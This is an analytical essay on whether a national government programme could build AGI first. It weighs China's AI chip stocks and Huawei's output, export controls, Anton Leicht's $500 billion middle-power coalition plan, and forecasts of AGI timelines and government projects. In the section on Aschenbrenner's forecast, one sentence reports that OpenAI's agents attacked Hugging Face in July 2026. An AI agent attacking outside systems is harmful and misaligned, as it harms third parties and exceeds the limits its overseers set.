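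On one reading, the state has been pursuing AGI ever since. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* notes that the 2017 plan included research on general AI models, and that President Xi Jinping urged scientists in 2018 to explore uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore new paths to AGI. Shanghai, Anhui province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also started AGI schemes.

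On the other reading, China mainly wants to put AI to work in its economy. The government announced its "AI Plus" initiative in 2024, aiming to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, makes AI Plus a top priority. It mentions AGI only in a clause about exploring paths towards it, which is less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, notes that the government's work report for the year doesn't mention AGI at all. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), takes the plan's cautious wording to mean that Beijing has no near-term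 date for AGI in mind and isn't committed to one method.

The documents are harder to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which doesn't imply matching people at everything. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but the 2017 plan used the same Chinese term. The Beijing institute is better evidence of interest in AGI because its task refers to human abilities.

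The Jamestown Foundation argues that China's research on general models and its use of them in industry are parts of one strategy. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of institutes, competitions and city programmes, with no central project and no budget close to the Apollo programme's. This evidence suggests that the government supports AGI research as one of several bets and puts most of its effort into using AI.

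### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source of AI chips available to Chinese users:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| In foreign data centres, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
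| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The ranges are wide because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies don't disclose their customers. News of a single alleged smuggling plot raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100 equivalents to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from the computing that Chinese AI companies seem to need and also reached 2.8 million, though its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

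About 1.8 million of the total are in China, close to the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Even counting the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, China had only about 1.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI.

A single training run could not use all of China's AI chips efficiently, because they come from more than a dozen designers and need different software. The largest group of one type, Huawei's Ascend 910C, adds up to about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Another 224,000 are H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which are much better at running models than at training them.

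### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations also calculated 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027, using what it considered very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production.

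High-bandwidth memory is the main shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough for only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. That stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

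State orders wouldn't solve this quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity, but the processors would be of little use without memory. The government could do more by giving Huawei all the memory made by CXMT, the largest Chinese producer. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get 65% of that memory in 2028, so getting all of it would raise Huawei's production by about half. Huawei would still make less than 2% of what Nvidia does, and other Chinese chip designers would get no memory from CXMT.

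A longer timeline would help China more. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as optimists hope, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, but Nvidia is already making more than that in 2026.

### Imports and remote access

China could have imported many more chips in 2026. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May officials had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the approved chips would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year.

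Most of the US-approved H200s seem not to have reached mainland China, largely because Beijing was restricting imports to make companies buy Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why.

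This is some of the best evidence about China's aims. A government that thought AGI was a few years away and wanted to build it first would have a strong reason to take 600,000 good training chips. Beijing held them back to protect its own chip industry, giving up the equivalent of about two-thirds of a year of Huawei's production. That suggests it isn't rushing to build AGI, though it may be preparing for a long race in which it can't rely on American suppliers.

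China may also lose much of the computing power it uses abroad. Remote access provides more than a third of China's computing power, according to ChinaTalk's figures. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a new American rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which could give some companies a way round it, and nobody yet knows how strictly officials will enforce it.

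### Electricity, researchers and companies

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. According to DigiChina, China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025. Solar panels there produce roughly 13% of their maximum output on average, so the new panels supply an average of about 40 gigawatts, twice the power needed for the largest training run Berg and Ho considered. China therefore has enough power to run less efficient chips in greater numbers, if it can make them.

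China would also have less trouble with security clearances, because most of its researchers are citizens and more of the best now stay in the country. But DigiChina notes that state universities and institutes make a larger share of discoveries in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies often fail to use these discoveries. The government could easily assign university scientists to a programme, but most of the people who know how to carry out large training runs work for private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

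The state influences these companies mainly through money. Contributors to DigiChina describe a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. The five-year plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods on state-funded projects, so a forced merger would reverse current policy. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI, but he is pursuing it as a private developer.

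DeepSeek's experience also shows how this influence can set a developer back. Epoch AI reports that the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, couldn't complete a run even with on-site help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It then designed V4, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, and gave Huawei early access that it denied Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would have around 5% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

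The Chinese government could take direct control if it decided to. The H200 restrictions show that it can make its largest technology companies give up chips they want.

### Whether pooling would help China more

Scarce chips make consolidation more tempting for China, though the proportional gain may be no larger than in the United States. If the largest Chinese developer uses a fifth of the country's chips, or about 360,000 H100 equivalents, pooling them all would give it five times as much computing power. At the end of 2025, pooling the chips of the five leading American developers would have given OpenAI 3.5 times as much, and taking over the large cloud companies' chips would have given it about eight times as much.

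For China, though, a fivefold gain would give a developer with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power about as much as OpenAI has. The state already plans a national network that would send work to underused data centres. Local governments built many of these to meet targets, without checking whether anyone needed them, so China may have more idle chips to use. However, the network would suit many small jobs better than one large training run.

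The opportunity is also shrinking. Nvidia's 2026 production will raise the world's total from about 20 million H100 equivalents to at least 43 million. If OpenAI's share stays at about 9%, it will have about 3.7 million at the end of the year. Chips inside China would reach about 3 million, assuming smuggling continues at the 2025 rate and the H200s stay in Hong Kong. A programme that used all of them would have about 80% of OpenAI's computing power and leave none for AI Plus.

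China could still come first if better algorithms mattered more than chips, if it stole an American model, or if American companies slowed down. Pooling its chips would also help it run a stolen model. But an obvious Chinese programme might lead the United States, which has far more chips, to pool its own.

### Leicht's plan for the middle powers

The most detailed plan for a middle-power attempt is *The Moonshot* (2026) by Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. It responds to the June export controls that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht was most worried that the American government had cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic security decision, apparently without thinking about them. He argues that a country needs its own frontier model if frontier AI becomes decisive for military and economic power and no ally can rely on American access. He accepts that both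 premises are disputed and has often questioned them himself.

Leicht thinks no single middle power could pay for the attempt or withstand American pressure to stop it. He proposes a coalition that would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and later invite Britain, Japan and South Korea. This would not be a national programme in the sense used here. It also aims to catch up with the frontier, which he thinks might take two years, rather than to reach AGI first.

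A small group of respected researchers would run the project like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it, but officials would stay out of the technical work. He estimates the cost over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as help with energy bills | $80 billion |
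| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the best parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | about $500 billion |

Leicht says his hardware figures could be off by a lot, and the number of chips is probably too low. The chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, while OpenAI expects to have more than ten in 2027. He reasons that the project would have few customers to serve at first. But if OpenAI still uses half its computing power for research, the coalition would need four years to reach the computing power OpenAI's researchers are due to have in 2027. Leicht also estimates that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost, according to Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

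### The conditions he attaches

The chips are the hardest part, because the United States could ban their export. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to retaliate. It could withhold the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, along with raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia depends on these supplies, so he hopes it would lobby the American government to leave the project alone. The threat would be a dangerous bluff without Japan and South Korea, which control much of the rest of the supply chain, and he doubts that either would reliably join. The November rule, which also requires licences for many chips sent to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, shows how readily the United States restricts chip exports.

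Leicht proposes recruiting most of the engineers from American frontier laboratories because they would bring unpublished methods. Employing them would cost more than it does in the US, since the project couldn't offer shares likely to become valuable. He also warns that recruits will bring less useful knowledge as laboratories divide their research into separate teams and rely more on AI agents. The project would also need American AI agents until it had its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing competing ones.

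Finally, members would have to commit most of their money irrevocably. Otherwise the United States could persuade one of them to leave by offering data centres or better access to its models. Leicht thinks a cheaper version would be worse than none, because members would spend a great deal and still depend on someone else's frontier model.

### What governments have set aside

Public budgets are far below this. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund is about 5% of Leicht's budget, and the gigafactories would have an eighth of the chips he thinks necessary, spread over sites meant to serve many users. In its June 2025 spending review, the British government set aside £2 billion for its whole AI action plan, about 0.5% of Leicht's budget.

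The coalition could afford much more. Leicht's $125 billion a year is roughly 0.5% of the combined GDP of the European Union, Canada and Australia, about the same share that the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. But the project would cost Britain about 3% of its GDP every year, which supports his view that no middle power could do it alone. He doesn't expect cabinets to approve such a sum for what they still consider a speculative bet.

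### Buying access or following behind

Leicht prefers that middle powers bargain for guaranteed access to American models while they still can, offering to host data centres and supply parts of the chip industry in return. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House recommends investing in skills, research and specialised parts of the supply chain, since the United States and China crowd the frontier.

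Forethought proposes that middle powers use the same economic strengths to demand access on the same commercial terms as American companies. If superintelligence became likely, they would also insist that its developers train it to refuse to help the United States or China overpower them. This would cost far less than $500 billion, but middle powers would need leverage at the right moment and a way to check how a developer trained its model.

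A country could also stay a few months behind the frontier, as the French company Mistral has tried to do. Leicht rejects this as a security strategy. If the United States keeps its best models secret, followers can't study or copy them, and if it sells them freely, importing them is cheaper.

His argument leaves out temporary or partial restrictions, which are what allies have faced so far. A hospital or ministry that lost an American model for a few weeks could manage with one that was four months behind. It could download an open-weight model in advance and keep enough chips to run it, so it wouldn't need a national developer. The best open-weight models are often Chinese, though, so some governments would want one from a supplier they trusted.

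In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj objects that an all-or-nothing plan could discourage allies from taking a smaller first step together. AI might also split into many specialised models, which would make a huge bet on one general model a costly mistake.

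## What forecasters expect, and when

A national programme can reach AGI first only if it starts early enough to finish before anyone else, so its chances depend on when AGI arrives and whether a government has a programme running by then. Forecasters have paid far more attention to when AGI will arrive than to when a government might start such a programme. About 1,900 people have predicted the date of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by October 2025 only 89 had predicted when a government would launch a large AGI project.

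### The earliest dates

The earliest dates come mostly from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of their milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

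In August 2026 Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, used a simplified calculation to forecast when an AI company could do without human programmers. He estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%, and expected that gain to double every five months. He thought a company could do without human programmers once AI made the work 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that level would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

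Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were all surprised by METR's November finding that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concludes that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance.

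All of these forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of this happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This is the closest of their milestones to AGI, but it is stricter than AGI because the AI has to beat top experts at virtually every task.

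Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman researcher will arrive. Extrapolating from AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and adjusting their earlier model to fit METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up gives February 2027. These results are close, but agreement between methods had also reassured Kokotajlo in August, three months before the surprise. Most of the methods rely on companies' reports about themselves or on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and could not settle why their earlier model had been wrong.

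Other observers disagree about how much to trust these forecasts. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam is much more sceptical, finding that the length of research task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But he uses little Anthropic data, because the company has released less detail, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is moving faster than its competitors, in which case a government would mainly be racing Anthropic.

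AI Futures Project clarified in August that all its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The actual dates may be later, because governments or companies could choose to go slower, and Amodei is asking for laws that would slow development.

### Later dates

In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car with robotic hardware. The model car requirement makes this date hard to compare with those of Lifland and colleagues, since AI could automate all office work and still be unable to assemble the car.

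The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports a much later date. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI existed by 2100. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which the chance reaches 50% is later still.

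Recent experience favours forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

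The same rule gives a date between March 2028 and September 2030 for OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher by March 2028, which is 15 months from December 2026. However, eighteen months is a short track record, and forecasters who correctly expected rapid gains in programming could still be wrong about how soon AI will do every other kind of work.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast in December 2026

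Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He thought it might be under way as early as late 2026. He would count a joint venture with AI companies, even without nationalisation.

No single national programme to build AGI was publicly known in December 2026. The newest frontier model in Zvi's *AI #197* was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the main political proposal was Amodei's plan for legislation to pace AI development. The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction of such a programme is still two years away, so the prediction hasn't failed.

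The events of 2026 count against his account of how a project would begin. He thought frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, might convince officials. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they attacked Hugging Face in July, but the accord and task force that followed did not merge any laboratories. He could reply that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure and that something worse would have a bigger effect. He also thought China would probably have launched a formidable AGI effort by this stage, but there is little sign of a central Chinese project.

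### Centralisation in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China centralises first, in mid-2026, when its government brings the country's AI projects together around one company and sends most new chips to a huge protected site. Dean's accompanying computing forecast keeps China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 12% but has the country move towards a single national effort. Each of the two or three largest American developers has 15–20% by the end of 2027, so China's combined effort still has less computing power than any of them.

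The American government moves more gradually. The leading company stays private during 2027 while officials tighten its security and then supervise it more closely. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company most of its competitors' computing power. That would be a national programme in the strict sense, but it would begin only when AI was already doing most of the research.

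AI Futures Project has so far predicted AI progress much better than government responses to it. In August 2026, it estimated that technical progress had run at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, but judged that the Chinese consolidation hadn't happened. Its forecasters said they weren't experts on China but would probably have heard if it had.

### Prices and base rates for a government programme

The prediction market Manifold, which runs mainly on play money, turned Aschenbrenner's forecast into a bet. Manifold's *Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* pays out only if a single American government project meets three conditions:

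- At least 200 core AGI researchers move to a secure location.
- The project is primarily a matter of national security.
- It spends a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes.

On 31 January 2025, after 42 people had traded, the price implied a 35% chance. That price is nearly two years old, and it looks high for such demanding conditions. On Berg and Ho's figures, a programme that matched Apollo's share of GDP would spend $244 billion a year. Spending at that rate through 2027 and 2028 would reach less than half of the trillion dollars, so the market could resolve as "no" even if a national programme existed. One commenter pointed out that governments tend to keep such projects secret, which would make a "no" controversial.

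Another question, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, sets a much lower bar. It requires only $10 billion of government investment in a single AI project, which doesn't have to aim at AGI. Nationalising a laboratory worth more than that would also count. In April 2026 the prices implied an 8% chance by 2026, 42% by 2027 and 59% by 2028. A year earlier the figure for 2026 had been 34%, so traders had become much more doubtful about an early start while still expecting one later. But only seven people had traded by April 2026, and small bets can move the prices in such a market a long way.

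The Metaculus question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) had received 89 forecasts by October 2025, with a median of November 2027. Forecasters disagreed widely. When the question had 70 forecasters, the median was April 2029, with a one-in-four chance of a launch before February 2026 and a one-in-four chance of none before September 2044.

Forecasters think it much less likely that a government will win:

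| Question | Chance | Forecasters or traders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government project develops the first AGI (Metaculus) | 10% | 90 | October 2024 |
| The same question (Metaculus) | 11% | not given | July 2026 |
| A nationalised organisation develops the first AGI (Metaculus) | 12% | 69 | December 2024 |
| A government or coalition is first to reveal human-level AGI (Manifold) | 9% | 60 | November 2025 |
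| The US government takes control of an American AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20% | 80 | November 2025 |

Forecasters' estimate of the chance that a government project will develop AGI first barely changed in nearly two years. Some of the forecasts may be old, since people often answer a question once and never update their answer. Many of the same people probably answered several of the questions, so the similar results are not independent evidence.

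*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses history to reach a higher figure. Among the past innovations it examines, the US government controlled 35% of those from periods of war or cold war and 19% of those from peacetime. The government controlled 38% of projects costing at least a billion dollars and 24% of cheaper ones. Adjusting for AGI's likely cost and for international tension gives an illustrative 30–31%. The samples are small, and one reader objected that the study applied the idea of government control poorly. The estimate also covers more than AGI built by the government, because a government can control a system that a company built. The method ignores how far ahead companies already are in AI, which is a good reason to put the chance of a government project reaching AGI first well below 30%.

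These figures are forecasts by a few dozen interested people on each site, often made more than a year ago. None comes from a systematic survey of experts.

### How much time a programme would have

A programme that began in early 2027 would finish in mid-2030 if it took three and a half years, as the Manhattan Project did, or in early 2035 if it took eight, like Apollo.

| Forecast | Expected date | Programme ending in mid-2030 | Programme ending in early 2035 |
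|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | about 3 years late | about 7½ years late |
| AI that automates all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | at least 2½ years late if it arrives by then | at least 7 years late if it arrives by then |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | mid-2028 | 2 years late | 6½ years late |
| Automated coder (Lifland, April 2026) | mid-2030 | level | 4½ years late |
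| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 2 years early | 2 years late |
| AGI before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | about 20 years early | about 15 years early |

A programme as long as the Manhattan Project would have had to start in mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner was publishing his essays, to finish by the end of 2027. To finish by October 2032, it could start as late as April 2029, but a programme as long as Apollo would have had to start in October 2024.

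If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050, researchers are probably missing something important, and a programme that started in 2027 would be unlikely to find it in three and a half years. The 2050 row in the table is therefore the most misleading, because later forecasts give a government more time but also make it less likely to know what to build. A new state laboratory would do best if AGI arrived in the early or mid-2030s, late enough for the laboratory to catch up but early enough for today's methods to be roughly right.

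A national programme that took over the leading AI companies might need only months to reach AGI, because it would inherit an industry, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build one. Forecasts of its timeline would then depend much less on how long earlier programmes took and much more on whether the merger slowed research.

### The chance of starting and the chance of winning

The chance that a national programme is first is the product of two others:

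chance of being first = chance that it starts in time × chance that it wins if it starts in time

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates:

| | AGI in about 2028 | AGI in about 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a programme starts in time | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that it wins if it does | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that it is first | 6% | 15% |

The 2028 column assumes that a government has hardly any time to act, but that if it did act, it would take over the leading companies shortly before they finished and so have a good chance of winning. If AGI arrives in 2033, a government has more time to pass laws and find money, but rivals also have more time to steal its work or catch up. In the 2028 column, a programme has only a 10% chance of starting, so its overall chance of coming first can be no higher than that. In the 2033 column, a programme that starts has only a 30% chance of coming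 first.

The same split works for Metaculus's forecasts. If AGI arrives around October 2032 and the median launch date for a programme is November 2027, a programme has at least an even chance of starting before AGI. An 11% chance of being first then implies that a programme, once started, wins at most about 22% of the time. This is a rough estimate because different people answered the three questions, but it suggests that Metaculus forecasters think a government is more likely to start a programme in time than to reach AGI first once it has started one.

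The two chances also affect each other. Officials are most likely to act when AGI looks close, and by then a programme that relies on new data centres or a new laboratory has too little time to get there first. A programme that seizes the leading company still could, though perhaps without making AGI arrive any sooner.
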